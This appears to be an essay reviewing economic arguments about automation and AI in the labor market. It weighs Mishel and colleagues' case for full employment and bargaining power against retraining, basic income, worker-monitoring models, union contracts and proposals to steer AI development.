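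Training programs may change who gets good jobs without increasing the number of them. From the fifth year on, Per Scholas had no effect on whether people worked, so its graduates earned more mainly by getting better jobs. Jacobs raises the possibility that some of them took positions other applicants would have filled, and a trial that compares trainees with a control group cannot rule this out. Harry Holzer reports in Brookings' *Will robots make job training (and workers) obsolete?* that employers in health care, information technology and advanced manufacturing had trouble filling middle-wage jobs. If so, training can fill vacancies without taking work from anyone. Mishel could reply that an employer with a persistent shortage should offer more pay, but new nurses would still take time to train.

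The most recent evidence is more favorable to retraining. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people in federally funded training with similar people who received only help with job search. The most common highly AI-exposed occupations in the sample included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025). For workers from highly exposed occupations, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mostly because they moved into less exposed work. People chose whether to train, so some of the gain may reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. The larger gains also came when jobs were plentiful. That fits Mishel's view that training helps workers when there are good jobs to move into, but it equally suggests that governments should combine training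 with full employment.

### The case for acting on wages first

Mishel and Bivens argue that their program makes sense whether automation is slow or fast. Full employment, stronger unions and higher labor standards raise pay if automation stays slow, and give displaced workers better jobs to move to if it speeds up. A government therefore does not need to predict the pace of automation before it acts.

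This is a good reason to adopt the program, but other measures are needed too, because worker power raises pay in the next job without replacing income between jobs. Mishel and Bivens call the shift in bargaining power a "huge political project", so it may also come too late for someone who loses a job this year. Holzer proposes wage insurance for such cases. A worker who earned $20 an hour and can find only a job paying $10 might receive half the difference for two years. The payment would replace part of the lost wages, though it would not create any good jobs.

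The claim about attention is the weakest of the four premises. Mishel and Bivens show that newspapers exaggerated the robot study, but not that the coverage reduced support for unions or a higher minimum wage. Fear of automation could just as well make workers more interested in joining a union.

### When basic income might be the only policy left

In the endnote, Mishel and Bivens say their strategy depends on bargaining power and institutions affecting wages, and on automation not having made workers obsolete at living wages. If supply and demand alone set pay, and technology had reduced demand for some workers so far that nobody would employ them at a living wage, a policy like basic income might be the only way to provide them with an income. They found no evidence in 2017 that this had begun, though advances in AI have since made the question more pressing.

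Suppose, for example, that a clerk's work is worth $25 an hour to an employer who pays $15. A union can bargain over the $10 difference. If software can do the same work for $8, the employer has little reason to keep paying even $15, and a union can delay the replacement but will struggle to prevent it. If a living wage is $18, the clerk now needs different work that is worth at least $18 an hour to someone. Bargaining power can help the clerk get a fair share of that work's value only if such work exists.

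The endnote describes a world in which both conditions fail, but workers who had become unemployable at a living wage would need support even if employers still had considerable power over pay elsewhere in the economy. Public jobs or wage subsidies could keep some of them in work, so basic income would not be the only option, but someone other than a private employer would have to pay.

People whose skills have lost value often take poorly paid work instead of remaining unemployed, so low unemployment does not prove that workers are still employable at a living wage. Minimum wage increases are a better test. Moderate increases have barely changed the number of low-wage jobs, which suggests that many low-paid workers are worth more to their employers than they earn, though it does not show that all of them could earn a living wage.

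### Basic income as a source of bargaining power

Supporters of basic income can object that Mishel and Bivens separate cash too sharply from worker power. A guaranteed income, they can argue, helps workers refuse or quit a bad job, as full employment does, and hold out longer in a strike.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) is the best test so far of whether a guaranteed income gives workers more bargaining power. In the experiment, 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50. If the money had increased their bargaining power, one would expect recipients to search longer and end up in better jobs. Their average spell without a job did last 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. But Vivalt and colleagues asked in detail about working conditions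 and found no improvement, and their results rule out hourly wage gains of more than 60 cents. Labor market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients mainly used the extra time for leisure.

This is strong evidence that cash alone did not help individuals bargain for better jobs, but a universal payment could work differently. The recipients were a tiny part of the labor market, so employers had no reason to change what they offered. If every worker could afford to turn down a bad job, employers might have to improve it or leave it vacant. Workers might also take more risks if they expected the payments to last for life. No trial of this kind can measure those effects, which remain theoretical.

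Other trials do not settle even the simpler question of whether recipients work less. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, identified 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four largest, which included 55% of the recipients in those 30 trials, they lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight, because half of the 30 gave money to 151 people or fewer, and the dropout rate, where Corinth and Mayhew could determine it, averaged 37%. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes instead, from more than 40 pilots, that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots, and its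 review also draws on nonrandomized studies and participants' accounts. Corinth and Mayhew warn that even the best trials took place during or soon after the pandemic and may not predict the effects of a permanent national program.

A modest fall in employment is not a decisive argument against basic income, because the policy is meant to give people money and some may reasonably prefer more free time. But it does mean the policy has to be justified as income support, and any gain in bargaining power is still unproven.

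Doubting that robots are taking jobs does not weaken that case. In a 2015 article, the Center for Economic and Policy Research criticized basic income advocates for claiming that automation was already doing so. It noted that productivity in grocery stores had barely grown since about 2005 despite automated checkouts. But the article left open the possibility that a basic income could be good policy, alongside Social Security, food stamps and low interest rates. Mishel and Bivens's evidence likewise weakens the case for basic income as a response to mass joblessness, which had not occurred, but not as a way to reduce poverty.

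## AI policy as a question of bargaining power

New technology can hurt workers who keep their jobs, for example if their employer uses it to speed up their work or cut their paid hours. Mishel and his colleagues at the Economic Policy Institute treat this as a matter of bargaining power. In their view, the same tool can raise pay or tighten employers' control over workers, depending on who decides how to use it in the workplace.

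Mishel and Heidi Shierholz made the argument briefly in 2017, in the Economic Policy Institute's *Robots, or automation, are not the problem*. They argue that spending on other goods creates jobs to replace those lost to machines, and blame workers' troubles on policy, including weaker labor standards, fewer unions and high unemployment. Mishel appears to have published nothing substantial on generative AI since 2023. His closest work is on Uber, whose software assigns, times and rates its drivers' work. His colleagues have extended the argument to AI.

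### Uber drivers and the clock

Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so they lack the legal protections of employees. Harris and Krueger (2016), in *Modernizing labor laws for twenty first century work*, proposed a new legal category, the "independent worker", for people who find customers through an intermediary such as Uber. They would have exempted these workers from minimum wage and overtime rules, arguing that a driver can run errands with both the Uber and Lyft apps open, and that this time can't be assigned to either company.

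Mishel and Ross Eisenbrey, a lawyer who was then vice president of the Economic Policy Institute, replied in the institute's *Uber business model does not justify a new 'independent worker' category* (2016). Uber already recorded to the minute how long each driver had the app on. Drivers had 15 seconds to accept a ride, and Uber could remove those who accepted fewer than about 80% of requests. Drivers could not see the destination before accepting, so they had to take trips that barely paid. In Los Angeles, a minimum fare of $4.65 left the driver with $2.40 after Uber's fees. Uber also guaranteed hourly earnings in some cities to drivers who met its conditions, which suggests that it could have administered a minimum wage.

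American courts have long distinguished between employees who are "engaged to wait" and people merely waiting for work, based on how quickly they must respond and how often calls come. Firefighters whose city called them back three to five times in 24 hours won pay for their waiting time, while police detectives who got fewer than two calls a week did not. A driver who may get several requests an hour and has seconds to answer is much more like the firefighters. For drivers with two apps open, Eisenbrey and Mishel suggest that the company whose ride the driver accepts should pay for the wait before it. This rule is workable but doesn't settle who pays a driver who waits an hour and goes home without accepting a ride.

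Harris objected that Uber does not control drivers' time, because they can switch off the app, while workers under a foreman cannot end their supervision at will. He did not dispute that software can count minutes. Eisenbrey and Mishel answer his objection with evidence of Uber's control while the app is on, which is the time a minimum wage would cover.

ITIF's *Labor law and gig economy* (2016) argues that courts can treat any benefit a platform gives its workers as a sign that it employs them, which gives platforms a reason to offer as little as possible. Eisenbrey and Mishel themselves cited Uber's earnings guarantee as a sign that it employs its drivers. But in Boise the guarantee came to $7.20 an hour after commission, five cents below the federal minimum wage, and drivers still had to pay for gas and repairs. Workers who depend on benefits a company offers voluntarily have little protection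 when it cuts its prices.

Two years later, Mishel calculated what drivers earned in the Economic Policy Institute's *Uber and the labor market* (2018). Earlier studies had disagreed partly because some counted Uber's commission or the cost of the car as the driver's income. Mishel subtracted Uber's fees and vehicle expenses and found that drivers averaged $11.77 an hour. After he also subtracted the extra payroll taxes that self-employed people pay and the cost of a modest benefits package, they earned the equivalent of a $9.21 hourly wage, below the local minimum wage in 13 of Uber's 20 major markets.

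He also found that the gig economy was tiny. About 833,000 people drove for Uber in a year, but they drove for an average of three months and 17 hours a week, so they did the work of roughly 90,500 full-time employees. Mishel estimated that all online platforms provided 0.1% of full-time-equivalent employment. He assumed that Uber made up two-thirds of the total, but the share would be small even if that assumption were well off. He wrote that a conference on the future of work should give gig work "at most a workshop, not a plenary". Uber's methods could still matter more than its headcount suggests, because a warehouse or an insurer can use similar software to manage ordinary employees.

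### How monitoring affects pay

Bivens and Ben Zipperer took up that wider use in their 2024 report on AI for the Economic Policy Institute. They draw on a model by the economist Samuel Bowles in which employers have two ways to get people to work hard. They can watch them closely, or they can pay enough that workers are afraid to lose the job. A simplified version fits in one line:

lowest wage that works = pay available elsewhere + (value of the effort saved by slacking ÷ chance of getting caught)

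Suppose a worker could earn $15 an hour elsewhere and values the effort saved by slacking at $2 an hour. If the employer catches slackers a quarter of the time, it has to pay $23 an hour to deter slacking. If software catches all of them, it has to pay only $17. The worker earns $6 an hour less but is no less productive. Bivens and Zipperer add that measured productivity may fall, because the firm spends more hours on supervision.

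Bivens and Zipperer illustrate the point with the "black box" in long-haul trucks. Regulators wanted it to check that drivers took their rest breaks, but trucking companies now use it to pay only for time when cargo is moving. During the port backlogs of 2021 and 2022, many truckers waited unpaid for hours or days, even though the same box could have proved they were in the queue. Bivens and Zipperer suspect that the Teamsters, the truckers' union, would have blocked the device in the 1950s, when the industry was heavily unionized, though nobody can test that.

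They conclude that the root of the problem is unbalanced power, not technology. The model supports a weaker claim, because cheaper monitoring lowers the wage in the example even though the worker's alternatives stay the same. Technology therefore does affect who gets the money. But Mishel's remedies also work in the model. If low unemployment raises pay elsewhere from $15 to $18, the employer has to pay $3 more no matter how good its software is, and a union can set the wage above what the employer would choose.

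### Whether general labor policy is enough

In the same report, Bivens and Zipperer wrote that few labor policies specific to AI would help workers much. Their main example was hiring software of the mid-2010s that rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months. Banning the filter would have helped some of the long-term unemployed at the expense of other unemployed people, because there were too few jobs. More public spending would have created jobs for both groups. Yet they also wanted rules specific to hiring software that would make firms legally responsible for its discrimination and let regulators audit it.

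The institute has since endorsed many more such rules. With three partner organizations, in the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, it asks Congress to:

- make employers disclose their use of electronic monitoring and automated decisions
- ban firing and discipline by AI without human involvement
- ban facial and emotional recognition at work, and the monitoring of union activity

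Most of this still fits Mishel's program. Workers cannot bargain over a system they do not know about, so disclosure helps them bargain, and a ban on automated firing is an ordinary labor standard. The partners also list collective bargaining first among their remedies and include low unemployment. But these rules depart from the 2024 claim that AI-specific policy has little to offer. In *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter to Congress, the Economic Policy Institute and its allies went further and asked for federal AI legislation that would set a minimum states could exceed.

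In its notes on a May event with Bivens and Zipperer, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) puts its level of alarm about jobs at "pretty low" and complains that too much of the policy debate is about measures tailored to AI. The same notes include a "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models, to slow demand for them. That is hard to reconcile with Bivens and Zipperer's view that AI could raise workers' living standards and that policy should concentrate on who gets the gains. The institute's economists also considered what to do if they were wrong and AI caused unprecedented job losses. They proposed redistributing ownership of AI and of the businesses it makes more productive, a remedy that does not rely on workers' bargaining power.

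In the autumn the Economic Policy Institute began a series of policy briefs with two other groups and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation. In the first, *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026), Mary Beech calls for larger and longer unemployment benefits that more people can claim. She warns that with a separate program for workers displaced by AI, someone would have to decide who qualified, and Congress would have to keep renewing it. Workers laid off in a recession also need the money just as much. Her position is close to Mishel's original one, and so is that of Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders in the second brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026). They support the PRO Act, a bill to make organizing easier, and argue that workers know best which protections their jobs need.

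### What unions have negotiated

The best-known agreement on AI is the Writers Guild of America's contract with the Hollywood studios, which followed a strike in 2023. According to Bivens and Zipperer, the contract lets writers use AI as a tool but bars studios from using it to undermine writers' claims to credit. Credit affects what a writer earns, so the clause protects income as well as reputation, but it does not oblige studios to commission as many scripts as before.

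Microsoft promised in an agreement with the AFL-CIO that it would stay neutral when its workers try to organize and would discuss how AI could improve productivity, pay and working conditions. Neutrality removes some of the risk that normally discourages people from joining a union. The promise to discuss AI is worth much less until those workers have their own union contract.

Bivens and Zipperer call both agreements encouraging first steps, and the terms show that a union can bargain over AI. There is much less evidence on results. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) draws on a survey of union members about their experience with such clauses. Members can report whether their employer respects a clause, but it is harder to know what would have happened to their pay or jobs without it.

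A contract with one company also has a weakness, because a firm that agrees to keep people in jobs its competitors automate may lose business to them. Two think tanks therefore want sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) warns that high union membership is sometimes not enough in a technological transition. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026) also considers boards that set standards for an industry. Unlike most other Americans, the writers already have something similar, since the studios bargain through a single association.

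### Steering the technology itself

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson offer the main alternative to this approach, although they share many of its aims. They want to influence which kinds of AI companies develop, as they argued in 2023 in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* and again in February 2026. AI could give a nurse or an electrician the information to do work that now requires a specialist, or it could replace them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think companies lean too far toward replacement. In 2023 they proposed taxing labor and equipment equally, so that firms would no longer save tax by automating, and funding research into tools that complement workers. They also wanted limits on workplace surveillance and a federal center of AI expertise to advise public agencies.

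Mishel's colleagues would accept much of this, and the limits on surveillance are nearly the same as their own. Both groups reject the idea that technology follows a fixed path and workers can only adapt to it. They disagree about where to intervene. Bivens and Zipperer do not want national policymakers "trying to micromanage how AI is used in specific workplaces", and would rather give workers the power to decide. But bargaining usually begins after someone has built the product. A union at an insurance company can negotiate over when the company uses claims software, but it has little influence over whether a developer designs that software to assist claims adjusters or replace them.

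The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can sort technologies in this way. With Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, he argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for many others. Satellite navigation replaced the street knowledge that taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, and it allowed almost anyone with a license to drive passengers for money. A policy against automating skilled work might have blocked it. This is a serious objection to government picking products, but it matters less for equal taxation, since removing a subsidy for machines does not require anyone to predict which machines will help. By Mishel's figures, many of the new drivers also earned less than the minimum wage, which makes the example less encouraging.

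### Mishel's 2017 test, then and now

Mishel and Shierholz reasoned that if automation were transforming the labor market, productivity would be growing quickly and companies would be buying a lot of equipment and software. They found instead that productivity growth was slow and investment in equipment and software was weak.

| Average annual growth (%) | 1973–1995 | 1995–2002 | 2002–2007 | 2007–2016 |
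|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Capital investment | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Information equipment | 12.9 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Software | 16.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The figures were good evidence against the robot scare of 2017, but they are weaker support for Mishel's view of earlier decades. Software investment grew as fast in 1973–1995 as in the boom that followed, with little effect on productivity. Much of the rise in wage inequality took place in those years, so slow productivity growth does not prove that technology had no effect on wages.

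Investment is no longer as reassuring. According to the institute's May 2026 notes, AI-related spending accounted for about half of U.S. economic growth in 2025, including data center construction and purchases by households whose shares had risen. Bivens and Zipperer judge that the stock bubble and internet investment of the late 1990s were much bigger. A share of economic growth cannot be compared with the growth rates in the table, but it is hard to describe 2025 as a year of fading technology investment.

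They consider the long-run effects on productivity highly uncertain. The test has also become harder to interpret. A data center is evidence that a few companies expect to sell a lot of AI, but other companies may use little of it or use it badly. A law firm that rents an AI model by the month can change how its staff work without buying any equipment.

Mishel's colleagues would not conclude from even a clear surge in productivity that workers were about to suffer. Productivity grew quickly in the late 1990s, when unemployment was low and most workers' wages rose. Productivity growth can therefore show whether technology is changing work unusually fast, but other evidence is needed to show who is losing.

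### Jobs and scarce skills

Studies of AI and employment disagree. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* compares several. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of job losses among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI and minimal changes for older workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in a government household survey that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations, though the survey is too small to support firm conclusions about narrow age groups. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year, and interest rates had been rising since March.

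AI may be affecting hiring more than existing jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds no "AI jobs apocalypse" but some sign of lower demand for young white-collar workers. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026. Personnel executives told researchers that they were merging roles and avoiding new hires where AI could do many of the tasks. Bivens and Zipperer think some companies are "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Better data could settle part of this. Beech's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI and do not connect the answer to what happens to their workers. So a finding of no clear effect is weak evidence that there is none.

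A hiring slump would matter to Mishel's argument even if nobody were laid off. Workers get much of their bargaining power from being able to leave for another job, and young workers without degrees made their gains after the pandemic by changing employers. An accountant with a secure job who cannot find another has lost some of that power, even if the unemployment rate has not changed.

Many professionals have relied only on their ability to leave for another job. Programmers and translators could demand high pay because few people could do their work, and most never needed a union. If AI lets less experienced people do the same work, or does it without them, that pay premium shrinks. A higher minimum wage would not help someone who earns several times that amount, and overtime rules would help few of them. Collective bargaining could replace some of the lost leverage, as it has for screenwriters,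 but only while employers still need people for the work. Professionals would therefore do best to organize while their skills are still valuable and a strike would cost the employer a great deal, although that is also when they have the least reason to think they need a union.
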